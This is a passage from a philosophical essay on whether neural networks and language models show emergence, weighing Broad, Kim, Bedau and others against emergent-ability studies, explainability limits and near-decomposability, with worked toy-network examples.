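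Whether a behaviour counts as emergent depends on which "other wholes" an investigator may study, and Broad did not settle this. Boogerd and colleagues argue that if the investigator may study only isolated parts, nearly everything is emergent, even the temperature of a mixture, since temperatures don't simply add up. If the investigator may study systems at least as complex as the one in question, nothing is emergent, because some of those systems will be almost identical to it or will contain it. They therefore allow only simpler systems, and they rule out testing a part under conditions copied from the whole. The bench tests satisfy both restrictions, because a unit connected to a few switches is simpler than a network, and the tester never needs to know which values the unit receives when the network runs.

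Attention, the step that mixes information from different positions in a text, looks more like the taps, because each position's share depends on the others. If two earlier words have equal scores, each gets a half. Adding a third word with the same score reduces each share to a third, although the first two words and their scores are unchanged. But the rule for calculating the shares stays the same, so someone who had learned it from pairs of words could apply it to a thousand, just as someone who knew exactly how the shared pipe divides the water could work out the flow from each tap.

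Broad's *The Mind and its Place in Nature* (1925) describes the mechanist's ideal as a world in which every particle obeys one elementary law, however complex the collection it belongs to. A language model comes closer to this ideal than most things in nature, because engineers chose the rules and the computer applies them everywhere. Once its weights are fixed, the probabilities it assigns to the next token follow from its parts.

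The small network's table shows why the network works as well as what it outputs. A derivation for a language model runs to billions of multiplications, and someone could read it without understanding why the model works. There may be no shorter derivation, but the result would still follow from the parts. Because the program usually picks each token partly at random, the actual text follows only if we include the random numbers. The derivation gives us the text, but studying the units alone would not settle whether that text is sound legal advice, which also depends on the law and the client's circumstances.

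### Why a new ability is not enough

A network's ability to recognise patterns is a systemic property, since no single unit has it, but Stephan says that such properties are compatible with reduction. He describes a modest form of emergentism, which holds that systems with emergent properties consist entirely of physical parts, that the emergent properties are systemic, and that they cannot differ unless the parts or their arrangement differ. According to Stephan, the connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland accepted just this form of emergence in 1986.

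Stephan, like Boogerd and colleagues, calls this weak emergence. Mark Bedau uses the term more narrowly, for behaviour that follows from the parts but that we can derive only by simulating them. Calling a network's abilities "emergent" in the broader sense tells us very little. Boogerd and colleagues complain that this notion is too weak to be useful, since every property that comes from a system's organisation qualifies. Sartenaer (2016) lists triviality among the standard challenges to accounts of emergence.

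The philosopher William Wimsatt accepts emergence being this common. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts a property as emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised as well as on what they are. The exactly-one network is a clear case. If we swap the connections from h1 and h2 to the output unit, the output will fire only when h2 − h1 exceeds 0.5. Since h2 never fires without h1, the lamp will never light, even though the three units are the same. But under Broad's definition, the investigator already knows the arrangement and can work out from the new wiring that the lamp will stay dark.

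### Weights that come from the whole network

Someone might object that the bench tests begin too late, after training. Training sets every weight in a unit according to the error of the whole network, so its weights may already reflect the whole network.

How a hidden unit changes during learning depends on its connections to the rest of the network. Suppose two networks contain identical hidden units, each with an activation of 0.5, and the output unit in each network has an error signal of 0.1. The hidden unit connects to the output with a weight of 2 in the first network and −2 in the second. Backpropagation gives the first hidden unit an error signal of 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the second −0.05. If an input with a value of 1 feeds each unit and the learning rate is 1, that input's weight rises by 0.05 in the first network and falls by 0.05 in the second. After thousands of such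 steps, two units that began the same may respond to different inputs.

Nobody could tell what a unit will come to detect by studying it alone before training. After training, however, we can measure each unit's weights apart from the rest of the network, and the network's behaviour follows from those weights however they were set. Similarly, a clockmaker may file a gear until it fits the other gears, but anyone can then measure the finished gear without the clock.

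If we instead treat the network and its training procedure as a single system, the trained weights do follow from its parts. The same rule changed the two hidden units in opposite directions, and it also applies to much simpler networks. Given the starting weights, the examples and their order, anyone with enough computing power could repeat the training.

### Stable parts and an unstable whole

Perhaps individual units are the wrong parts to consider. Biologists explain cells through pathways and organelles more often than through atoms, and researchers who study language models look for groups of units that perform a particular function. A group might behave differently in the network than it does when tested separately.

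Boogerd and colleagues argue that this happens in cells. In their simplest model, one enzyme turns a substance X0 into X1, a second turns X1 into X2, and a third turns X2 into X3. The amounts of X0 and X3 stay constant, while X1 and X2 can vary. An investigator can study one half of the system by holding X2 constant and the other half by holding X1 constant. Each half can be stable, meaning that it returns to its steady level after a small disturbance, while the whole system is unstable.

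A made-up set of rates shows how:

- With X2 held constant, each extra unit of X1 disappears at a rate of 1 a minute.
- With X1 held constant, each extra unit of X2 also disappears at a rate of 1 a minute.
- Each extra unit of X1 raises X2 by 1 a minute, because the second enzyme has more to work on.
- Each extra unit of X2 raises X1 by 4 a minute, mainly because X2 stimulates the first enzyme.

If X1 is 2 units too high and X2 is 1 unit too high, X1 changes by −2 + 4 = 2 units a minute and X2 by −1 + 2 = 1 unit a minute, so both move further from their steady levels. This happens because the product of the halves' effects on each other (1 × 4) exceeds the product of their self-corrections (1 × 1). Boogerd and colleagues add that each half must affect the other. The rates must also respond nonlinearly, so that their sensitivity changes with the state of the system. Otherwise a system that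 was stable under one set of outside conditions would be stable under all of them.

Boogerd and colleagues conclude that nobody could predict the behaviour of the whole from simpler subsystems, even in principle, which would make it emergent by the horizontal condition. They say it does not meet the vertical condition, because what the parts do inside the cell explains everything the cell does. But even the horizontal claim seems too strong. They also say that biochemists can measure in a test tube how each enzyme's rate depends on the substances around it, and that these measurements are enough to determine everything an organism can do. Someone with the three rate equations could combine them and find the instability without ever having seen the whole chain. An investigator who knew only that each half is stable when the other is held still would fail to predict it. This is a real risk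 in research, but a more thorough study of the parts would avoid it.

Within a single run of a simple feedforward network, or of a language model, signals pass only from earlier layers to later ones. By the standard of Boogerd and colleagues, this one-way influence rules out the kind of instability they describe. Networks with loops are different. Suppose unit A fires if it received either an outside pulse or a signal from unit B one step earlier, and B fires if it received a signal from A one step earlier. Separately, each unit responds to a pulse and then falls silent, but when connected in a loop they pass a single pulse back and forth indefinitely. The pair therefore keeps a record of the pulse, which neither unit can do alone. This is a good analogue of the enzymes, and it follows from the two rules above.

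A language model writing a paragraph is also in a loop, because the program adds each token to the text that the model reads on its next run. Suppose a model gives a phrase a 20 per cent chance of recurring after it has appeared once, 50 per cent after twice and 90 per cent after three times. A single run on a text that already contained the phrase three times would show that the model could get stuck repeating itself, but a researcher who tried only ordinary texts, one run at a time, might never suspect this. The looping follows from what the model does in single runs, as long as those runs cover the kinds of text that the loop can produce.

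### Reduction by causal role

Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, offers a way to tell which properties could meet the vertical condition. He sets out three steps for reducing a property:

1. Define the property by its causes and effects.
2. Find the state or mechanism in the system that has those causes and effects.
3. Explain how it manages to have them.

Biologists reduced the gene in this way. They defined a gene as whatever passes characteristics from parents to offspring, found that DNA does this, and used molecular biology to explain how. We can likewise define "registering exactly one" in the exactly-one network as being in a state that a single active input produces and that turns on the lamp. The hidden pattern (1, 0) fills this role, and the thresholds explain how.

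A different state fills the role in the network with only one hidden unit, where the hidden unit is off and the output unit receives a total of 1. Many philosophers conclude from such cases that the property is irreducible, since it isn't identical with either state. Kim replies that each instance of the property has exactly the causal powers of the state that fills the role on that occasion, so there is no reason to count it as something extra. He also thinks a property with very different underlying states is too mixed to be useful in scientific laws. His second point is debatable, but it doesn't affect whether we can derive the behaviour of a particular network, because each network has its own definite states.

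On Kim's account, a property is irreducible only if we can't define it by its causes and effects. He thinks the felt qualities of experience, such as how pain feels, are probably irreducible. He is more optimistic about reducing perception, reasoning and the use of information, since engineers can design machines to do these things and arguably already have.

The main theories of content suggest that aboutness belongs with reasoning rather than pain. On the function theory, for example, a hidden unit is about dogs if its responses to dogs explain why training kept its connections. This is a condition on causes and effects, though some lie in the past or outside the network. If a unit meets it, the unit's aboutness is reducible in Kim's sense, provided we include the unit's history and surroundings among the facts we reduce it to.

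Causal theories make it hard to argue that a network's intentionality is both genuine and irreducible. They give us a way to find out whether a network's states are about anything, but a network that passes their tests has reducible intentionality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers regard intentionality as strongly emergent. If they are right that no causal definition captures it, we can't establish that a network has it by examining the causes and effects of the network's states.

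Even then, the network's behaviour would remain reducible. Producing a word is an event with causes and effects, and it consists in the output units having certain values. Stephan points out that it is hard to see how a property we can't analyse in terms of behaviour could have any effects. If a network's intentionality were such a property, it could hardly explain why the network produces one word rather than another.

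### Whether the whole acts back on its units

This conclusion may seem to conflict with the claim that a network's higher-level structure changes what its lower-level parts do. French and Thomas (2015), in *Interactive Effects of Explicit Emergent Structure*, contrast a stalagmite, which forms from drops of water but then influences nothing, with structures that affect the processes that produced them. They think any network that learns from feedback has an implicit form of this "interactive emergence", because the weights it acquires change how it classifies later inputs.

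They are more interested in structures that a system encodes separately and then uses. Their model TRACX receives a continuous stream of syllables. When it recognises two items that have often occurred together, it replaces them with its hidden pattern for the pair and uses that pattern as a new input. Another network, by Cowell and French, monitors its weights for regular associations. When it finds that beaks go with birds, it gradually forms the explicit rule "if beak, then bird". A kiwi has a beak but otherwise looks rather like a rodent, so the rule conflicts with the network's classification by appearance and slows its response.

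French and Thomas say that such a rule has causal powers if its presence affects how the system processes later inputs. By that standard, the beak rule has them. But once the network has encoded the rule, it is another part of the network and affects the other parts through connections. No unit in these models has to depart from its equation. Someone who knew all the parts, including the rule, could derive the slower response to the kiwi.

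Strong downward causation would require parts to behave in a whole in ways that don't follow from their behaviour in simpler systems. Stephan argues that the whole would then seem to exert an influence of its own on them. To test a network for this, a researcher could record every input to a unit during a run, calculate the unit's response from its weights, and compare the result with what the unit did. A mismatch that persisted after the researcher had ruled out faulty hardware and rounding errors would be evidence of downward causation. Computers ordinarily run these programs successfully, which is evidence against it.

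Kim is known for a more general argument against downward causation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Suppose a model's thought of a spider causes it to think of the number 8, and each thought depends on a pattern of activations. The second thought occurs whenever its pattern does, so the first thought can cause it only by causing that pattern. But the earlier activations are already enough to produce the pattern. Unless the pattern has two separate and sufficient causes, the first thought causes neither the pattern nor the second thought.

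Some philosophers, including Tim Crane, respond by denying that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Whether that principle holds for brains may be an open question, but its equivalent is hard to deny for a network, where the program calculates each layer's values from earlier values. A better response is that the thought and the earlier activations are not competing causes. If the model's thinking of a spider on this occasion is identical to that pattern of activations, as Kim's own account of reduction suggests, then the thought causes the answer. The swapping experiments on Claude make sense on this view, because replacing the pattern for "spider" replaces a cause of the answer "8".

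Most accounts of strong emergence include downward causation, but David Chalmers does not think it is essential. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires only that truths about the emergent property can't be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. A network could have such a property, perhaps some form of experience, that made no difference to any of its units, so every word the network produced would still follow from its weights and inputs.

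## Whether the behaviour can be known without running the network

People who call neural networks irreducible often mean that someone who had a language model's weights, its input and any random numbers the program uses might still have to run the model to find out what it will write. This claim is about whether there are shortcuts to the result, and it assumes that the parts determine the result.

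### Derivable, but only by simulation

Bedau (1997) defined the idea precisely in *Weak Emergence*. A system has small-scale states, which are the states of its parts, and a rule for how they change over time. It also has large-scale states, which consist entirely of small-scale ones. A large-scale state is weakly emergent if we can derive it from the rule and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system. Outside conditions include the starting state and any random events, so a model's text could qualify even though the program picks tokens partly at random.

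Bedau's main example is John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. One pattern of five living cells, the glider, reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal. We therefore know without running the game that an undisturbed glider will be 1,000 cells further along after 4,000 steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and throws off debris. Bedau knew of no way to tell whether it would grow forever except to run the game. Running it shows that the pattern settles down after 1,103 steps.

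For Bedau, whether a state is weakly emergent depends on which derivations exist, regardless of what people know. Even a being that could calculate at any speed would have to simulate the system to derive such a state. Weak emergence is therefore hard to establish, because failing to find a shortcut does not prove that none exists.

Stephen Wolfram's term "computational irreducibility" describes much the same thing. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result with substantially less computation than the process itself takes. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) reports Wolfram's view that constraining machine learning to be understandable would prevent it from using the power of such processes. But the result of an irreducible process still follows from its rule and starting state, so it is not emergent in Broad's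 sense.

### Chaos and shortcuts

The rule from the first section that replaces x with μ × x × (1 − x) at each step is called the logistic map. It leaves nothing to chance, yet with μ = 4, two starting values that differ by 0.001 soon lead to unrelated results:

| Step | Starting at 0.300 | Starting at 0.301 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.842 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
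| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |

Yet for μ = 4, a formula lets us calculate the value after n steps without calculating the earlier ones. We take the angle whose sine is the square root of the starting value, multiply it by 2ⁿ, and square the sine of the result. But for the hundredth value, the multiplication enlarges any error in the starting angle by a factor of about 10³⁰, so we would need to know the starting value to more than thirty decimal places. For most other values of μ that produce chaos, nobody knows such a formula.

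An imprecise starting point and the lack of a shortcut can each make behaviour hard to predict. Imprecision matters much less for networks than for the weather, because a computer stores a network's weights and inputs as exact digits. But two machines may round slightly differently, which can change a close choice between two tokens, and the texts may have little in common from then on.

### Single passes and loops

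A feedforward network takes the same number of steps on every input. The exactly-one network always takes two, one to calculate its hidden units and one to calculate its output. A language model with 100 layers works through all 100 to score the next token. Each layer may involve billions of multiplications, but there is no distant future state to predict, so running the network is already a fairly direct way to get the answer. A smaller network might give the same outputs with less work, and nobody has proved this impossible for a large trained model.

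In a recurrent network, some signals loop back, so it can run for any number of steps. Even so, we can sometimes predict its output without running every step. Suppose we wire the output of the exactly-one network back to its first input, start that input at 0, and keep the second input at 1. The output will alternate between 1 and 0, starting with 1, so after a million steps it will be 0, because a million is even.

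For some systems with loops, however, no general shortcut exists. Conway showed that patterns in the Game of Life can act as logic gates and together carry out any computation. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop, so no single procedure can determine the fate of every pattern in Life. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks can also carry out any computation if their activations have unlimited precision, so the same limit applies to them. These proofs rule out a method that works for every pattern or every network, but a particular network may still have a shortcut, just as we can predict the path of a glider without running Life.

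A language model that reads its own output also runs in a loop, but real models have limited precision and can read only a limited amount of text at once. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that reads the last 1,000 of them could receive about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different full-length texts. If the program always picked the highest-scoring token and never stopped, the model would eventually read the same 1,000 tokens again and repeat itself from there. Turing's result therefore doesn't strictly apply, because the number of cases is finite, but 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ is far too many to list in practice.

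For current language models, we can therefore only presume that there is no shortcut. That presumption is reasonable for the exact wording of a long answer, since nobody has a general method that is faster than running the model, but it is wrong for many other features of a model's behaviour. We can be fairly sure that a good model will answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, and that a model stuck repeating a phrase will probably keep repeating it. Bedau's definition applies to one large-scale state at a time, so anyone who claims that a model is weakly emergent should specify which aspect of its behaviour they think needs simulation.

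### Predicting a network that nobody has trained

A larger network that nobody has trained has no weights to run, so researchers can only extrapolate from smaller ones. Extrapolation works well for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power, and researchers have followed this curve over more than seven orders of magnitude.

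Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities did not follow such a curve. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. A standard example is adding three-digit numbers, on which one set of models scored 1 per cent with 6 billion weights, 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion.

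Another case is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights and no major change of design, later did better than chance.

This unpredictability differs from Bedau's. He asked whether someone who has all of a system's parts can work out its behaviour without simulating it, whereas Wei and colleagues were trying to predict one network's abilities from the performance of others. An ability could appear without warning as networks grow and still be easy to derive from the weights of the network that has it.

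### Jumps that come from the scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps could come from the researchers' choice of metric. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power:

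| Accuracy per token | Average number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 6.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |

The average rises by the same 1.5 tokens in each row, but most of the gain in the last column comes in the final step, so a researcher who looked only at that column would see almost no improvement and then a leap. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed to metrics that give partial credit, many of the leaps became smooth curves.

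Assuming that errors are independent is a simplification. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier errors raise the error rate at later steps in long repetitive tasks, so accuracy falls more sharply as the output gets longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that success usually depends on a few key tokens, and cites a measurement in which about 9 per cent of tokens were key. If only one of the ten tokens were ever in doubt, the chance of a correct answer would equal the accuracy on that token, and the scoring would produce no leap. Whether a metric exaggerates a jump therefore depends on how the errors are distributed.

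Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. On six of their tasks, the loss improved even among small models whose accuracy was no better than chance. But they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter rather than a long string.

A multiple-choice score can still hide gradual progress, because the model gets no credit until the right option overtakes the others. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) therefore used continuous measures on two such tests, including the probability that the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer. Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores (0.75)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75. It reports that performance on every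 measure stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level and then began to improve. If that level were known in advance, the smooth loss curve would help to predict when the ability will appear, but so far researchers have found such levels by watching models cross them.

More recent work shows that scoring does not explain every jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks that had learned addition from different random starting points, and tested them on longer sums. It scored each network by its highest loss on any single token, a continuous measure, and the scores still formed separate clusters. An ability may therefore depend partly on luck in training, and a researcher who trained only one network of each size could mistake a lucky run for an effect of size.

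*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time, and interprets this as a real reorganisation. Both studies used small models, so they show that sudden change is possible but not how often it happens in large ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still describes the suddenness as contested.

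Prediction is also still limited. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, say that the difficulty is complexity rather than hidden information, since researchers can record every weight and activation during training. They expect a theory of averages and other summary statistics, like the one physics has for gases. Such a theory could succeed even if a model's exact words can't be predicted without running it. But they say that nobody can yet calculate from first principles how steeply the loss will fall in realistic cases. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, adds that no systematic theory predicts which forms of reasoning will appear at a given scale.

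### What should count as emergence

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that there was no evidence that the whole of a large model is greater than the sum of its parts. The smooth curves don't support a claim that general, because they show only how performance changes from one model to the next. The exactly-one network does something that none of its units can do, even though there is no jump in performance to explain.

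Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think this debate has focused on the wrong thing. In their view, emergence requires a new, shorter description of a system that still predicts what it does while leaving out the lower-level details. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water by its pressure and flow without following each molecule. A sudden change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A computer program may work only once someone writes its last loop, but nobody would call that emergence.

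Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, and say that "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- **Scaling:** adding more components produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
- **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly into a new organisation, as water does when it freezes.
- **Compression:** the system forms condensed representations and uses them to do better.
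- **Novel bases:** it discovers a small "alphabet" of elements for encoding regularities.
- **Generalisation:** what it acquires on one task helps with different ones.

Test scores alone can't establish these conditions for a language model. Krakauer and colleagues point out that, unlike molecules, the units of a network are each adjusted individually by training on a huge body of human text. A good score might reflect a compact inner model of the subject or an enormous collection of separately learned responses. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out which. Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence so far provocative but incomplete.

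Their requirement of a simpler description seems to conflict with Bedau's requirement that the behaviour be derivable only by simulation, but a system can meet both. We can predict the glider's position without simulating it because it has a simple description. But we might have to run a simulation to discover that a pattern forms, and then be able to describe the pattern briefly. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain requires both for weak emergence, because otherwise a patternless jumble could qualify merely by being hard to derive.

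### The complexity gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a proof that a much simpler explanation of a model must differ from the model on some inputs. Rao measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose an explanation has a program shorter than the model's shortest program. If the explanation gave the same output as the model on every input, it would compute the same function, so its program would also be a program for the model. But no program for the model can be shorter than the shortest one, so the explanation must give a different output on at least one input.

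The theorem is correct, but it depends on three assumptions: an explanation is a function that gives an output for every input, its simplicity is measured by the length of its shortest program, and a single wrong output counts as a failure.

Many explanations don't try to reproduce a model's outputs. An account of why the model answered "8" to the question about spiders can be correct without covering any other question. Rao himself shows that explanations limited to one region of the inputs can be much simpler. One failure also doesn't make an explanation worthless. If a network added every pair of numbers correctly except one, "it adds" would be wrong about that pair but would still explain nearly everything the network does.

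The length of the shortest program is also a poor guide to what people can understand. If we attached a million idle units to the exactly-one network, its wiring diagram would become unreadable, but the shortest program for its function would stay the same. "It fires when exactly one input is on" would still be a perfect explanation. But a short program can also explain very little. Suppose a network learns a board game by playing against itself. The training program, its random numbers and the rules of the game are enough to recreate the network, so they are together a perfect explanation by Rao's definition. They might be far shorter than the list of weights, yet nobody could tell from reading them why the network prefers a particular move.

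Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't measure how long a program runs. A very short program can generate the logistic map, however much computation it takes to reach the millionth value. So the theorem is irrelevant to whether a network's behaviour can be known without running it.

Rao also overstates how hard random functions are to approximate. He says that for a function with n on-off inputs and random answers, any explanation shorter than about 2ⁿ − n bits will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the input combinations. With 20 inputs, there are about a million answers. An explanation could list three quarters of them and, for the rest, give whichever of 0 and 1 is more common among them. That takes about 790,000 bits, well under the limit, and is wrong on at most an eighth of the combinations. Random functions are hard to compress, but they are a poor model of a trained network,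 which is useful because it has picked up patterns.

### Cheng's argument from expert systems

Cheng goes further than Rao and concludes that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones nobody can explain. On Cheng's definition, fully explaining a language model means giving a set of human-readable rules that describes its behaviour on all inputs. Such a set would be equivalent to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s in which engineers wrote down specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so no such set of rules can cover everything a language model does.

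The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. If it means any program that follows explicit rules, a complete set of rules would be an expert system, but history doesn't show that all such programs are weak. If it means the programs that engineers actually built, history does show that they were weaker, but rules that researchers extracted from a language model would not be one of those programs. The engineers had only the rules that specialists could state and that the engineers had time to write down, so their failure is good evidence about that method but little evidence about rules that someone might find by examining a trained network.

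"Human-readable" is ambiguous too. A language model is already a set of explicit rules for multiplying and adding numbers. A person could read any one of these rules and carry it out with a pencil, as the man in Searle's room does. In that sense there is a readable rule set exactly as capable as the model. If "human-readable" instead means short enough for someone to grasp as a whole, there may well be no such set for a large model. That would be a limit on human memory and patience, and it wouldn't follow that the valuable abilities lie in whatever the short rules leave out. Park describes a small network that learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Researchers worked out the network's method, and doing so did not make it any less able.

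Cheng tries to close this gap by arguing that the obstacle is one of principle. A skilled butcher's best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the blade and the bone, and each of these depends on the others. Cheng thinks discrete rules can't capture quantities that vary continuously and together. But he also says that a thick enough manual could in theory describe the butcher's skill, which makes the obstacle a practical one. Mathematicians routinely describe such quantities with equations. The three rate equations for the enzymes in the previous section fit on a few lines, and they describe amounts that change continuously and affect one another. In a computer, even a network's "continuous" values are discrete, because a number stored in 16 bits can take at most 65,536 values.

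Cheng also appeals to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a language model couldn't explain itself. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements. This limits what a system can prove, but it doesn't stop the system from containing a full description of itself. Some programs, for example, print their own complete code.

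## Whether the network divides into parts with separate jobs

An engineer who can derive everything a network does from its weights may still be unable to say what any part of the network is for. In the exactly-one network, the engineer can say what the hidden units are for, because they have separate jobs. A larger network may have no unit or group of units with a job of its own.

### Nearly decomposable systems

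In the 1960s Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, described "nearly decomposable" systems, which people can study piece by piece. The parts of such a system form groups, and each part affects the others in its group much more strongly than it affects anything outside. Bechtel and Richardson (1993), in *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, quote Simon's two conditions. In the short run, each group behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only through some overall quantity.

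Suppose two neighbouring flats have two rooms each. The rooms in one flat are at 24 and 16 degrees, and those in the other are at 12 and 8. The difference between rooms in the same flat halves every minute because the door between them is open. The difference between the two flats' averages shrinks by only 1 per cent a minute because the wall is thick. After ten minutes, the rooms in the first flat are both at about 19.5 degrees and those in the second are both at about 10.5. Someone studying how the first flat's rooms even out could ignore the second flat for those ten minutes. Over several hours, they would need to know the second flat's average temperature, but not which of its rooms started warmer.

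Strong interactions between groups make this impossible and increase the number of things an investigator has to track. Bechtel and Richardson take an example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. If six genes each come in two versions and vary independently, 6 numbers describe their frequencies in a population. If the genes are linked, the investigator needs the frequency of every combination, which takes 63 numbers.

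Simon expected complex natural systems to be nearly decomposable, and he supported this with a story about two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. One builds stable assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger assembly, and joins ten of those into a watch. The other's watch falls apart unless all 1,000 parts are in place. Customers often interrupt both watchmakers, and each interruption destroys any unfinished assembly. If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added, a watchmaker can add ten parts without interruption about 90 per cent of the time, but 1,000 parts only about 4 times in 100,000.

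This gives us little reason to expect separate parts in a trained network. Backpropagation adjusts all the weights of a complete network together, so no part has to survive on its own first. Even in living things, Richard Levins and William Wimsatt pointed out, parts that evolve together can specialise and come to depend on one another, so a system that began as nearly decomposable may not stay that way. Units that learn together could also specialise and become interdependent.

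### Decomposition and localisation

Bechtel and Richardson describe two assumptions that scientists make when they explain a system by its parts. Decomposition is the assumption that what the system does can be divided into component tasks, and localisation is the assumption that each task has a component that performs it. A component need not be in one place, so a pattern spread over many hidden units could count as one. Either assumption can turn out to be false, and Bechtel and Richardson think scientists often learn more from the failures than from the successes, because the failures reveal influences that nobody had considered.

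Research into a system's parts often goes through the same three stages, which *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) illustrates with language. In 1861 Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to one area at the front of the brain. This is a simple localisation, which assigns one ability to one component. In 1874 Carl Wernicke distinguished several language tasks and placed them in different areas. This is a complex localisation, in which each component does part of the task and passes its result forward. Later researchers usually discover feedback as well, and so describe an integrated system, whose components still do different things but continually adjust one another.

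Explanations of fermentation changed in the same way. Biochemists first explained it as a chain of reactions, and textbooks still draw it that way. But some steps produce substances that other steps use up, so reactions far apart in the chain regulate each other. Each reaction still has its own enzyme, but nobody can understand its rate without considering the other reactions.

Connectionist networks fit this scheme only partly. Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* treats them as models of mechanisms. A feedforward network divides into layers that work in sequence, but a network with loops requires the methods scientists use to study integrated systems. Bechtel's main example is Jeffrey Elman's next-word network, which matched verbs to their subjects across intervening clauses. Elman used grammar to identify this agreement as one of the network's tasks, but he found no component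 for it among the 70 hidden units. Instead, he used principal component analysis to find dimensions on which the activation pattern across all the hidden units differed between "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boy".

Bechtel counts this as decomposition and localisation even though the information is distributed. That seems generous, because Elman found where in activation space the network records whether the subject is plural, but this doesn't identify a part of the network that does a particular job. To complete the localisation, we would also want to know which connections produce the record and which use it to choose the verb.

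Another danger is to divide the task sensibly and then assume that the system divides it the same way. In 1842, Justus Liebig proposed a complete scheme of animal nutrition based on the chemical composition of food and waste. He assumed that animals only break food down, which fitted his data, but Claude Bernard later showed that they also build up substances. Similarly, an investigator who assumed that every network for exclusive or contains an "at least one" detector would not find one in the version by Rumelhart and colleagues with a single hidden unit.

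### What damage can show

One way to find out what a part does is to remove it and see what goes wrong. *Emergence in the brain, Part I* (2023) lists studies of brain damage among the methods that depend on near-decomposability. If distant parts interacted as strongly as neighbouring ones, the effects of an injury would say little about the injured part. In the exactly-one network we can remove a hidden unit by fixing its activation at 0:

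| Inputs on | Intact network | Without h1 | Without h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | Off | Off |
| One | On | **Off** | On |
| Both | Off | Off | **On** |

Removing h1 makes the network fail only when exactly one input is on, and removing h2 makes it fail only when both are on. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation when one injury impairs one task but spares another, and a second injury does the reverse. They have often taken it as evidence that the two tasks depend on separate components.

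This network does have two components, but the table could mislead us about their jobs. Component h1 fires when both inputs are on as well as when only one is, though the table might suggest that h1 handles single inputs and h2 handles pairs. Bechtel and Richardson borrow a similar warning from the psychologist Richard Gregory. If a radio hums when we take out a resistor, it doesn't follow that the resistor is a hum suppressor.

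A part can also have a job that we can't discover by damaging that part alone. Suppose we add a copy of h2, connected to the output in the same way. With both inputs on, the output unit receives 1 − 2 = −1 and stays off. If we remove either copy, it receives 0 and still stays off. An investigator who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither copy mattered, yet removing both makes the lamp light when it shouldn't.

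A double dissociation also doesn't require separate components. In the two-weight memory from the section on beliefs, changing the weights from 2 and 1 to 1.5 and 1.5 erased the second item and spared the first. Damage that changed them to 1.5 and 0.5 would instead lower the first answer from 3 to 2 and leave the second at 1. Together these form a double dissociation, although both weights contribute to both answers.

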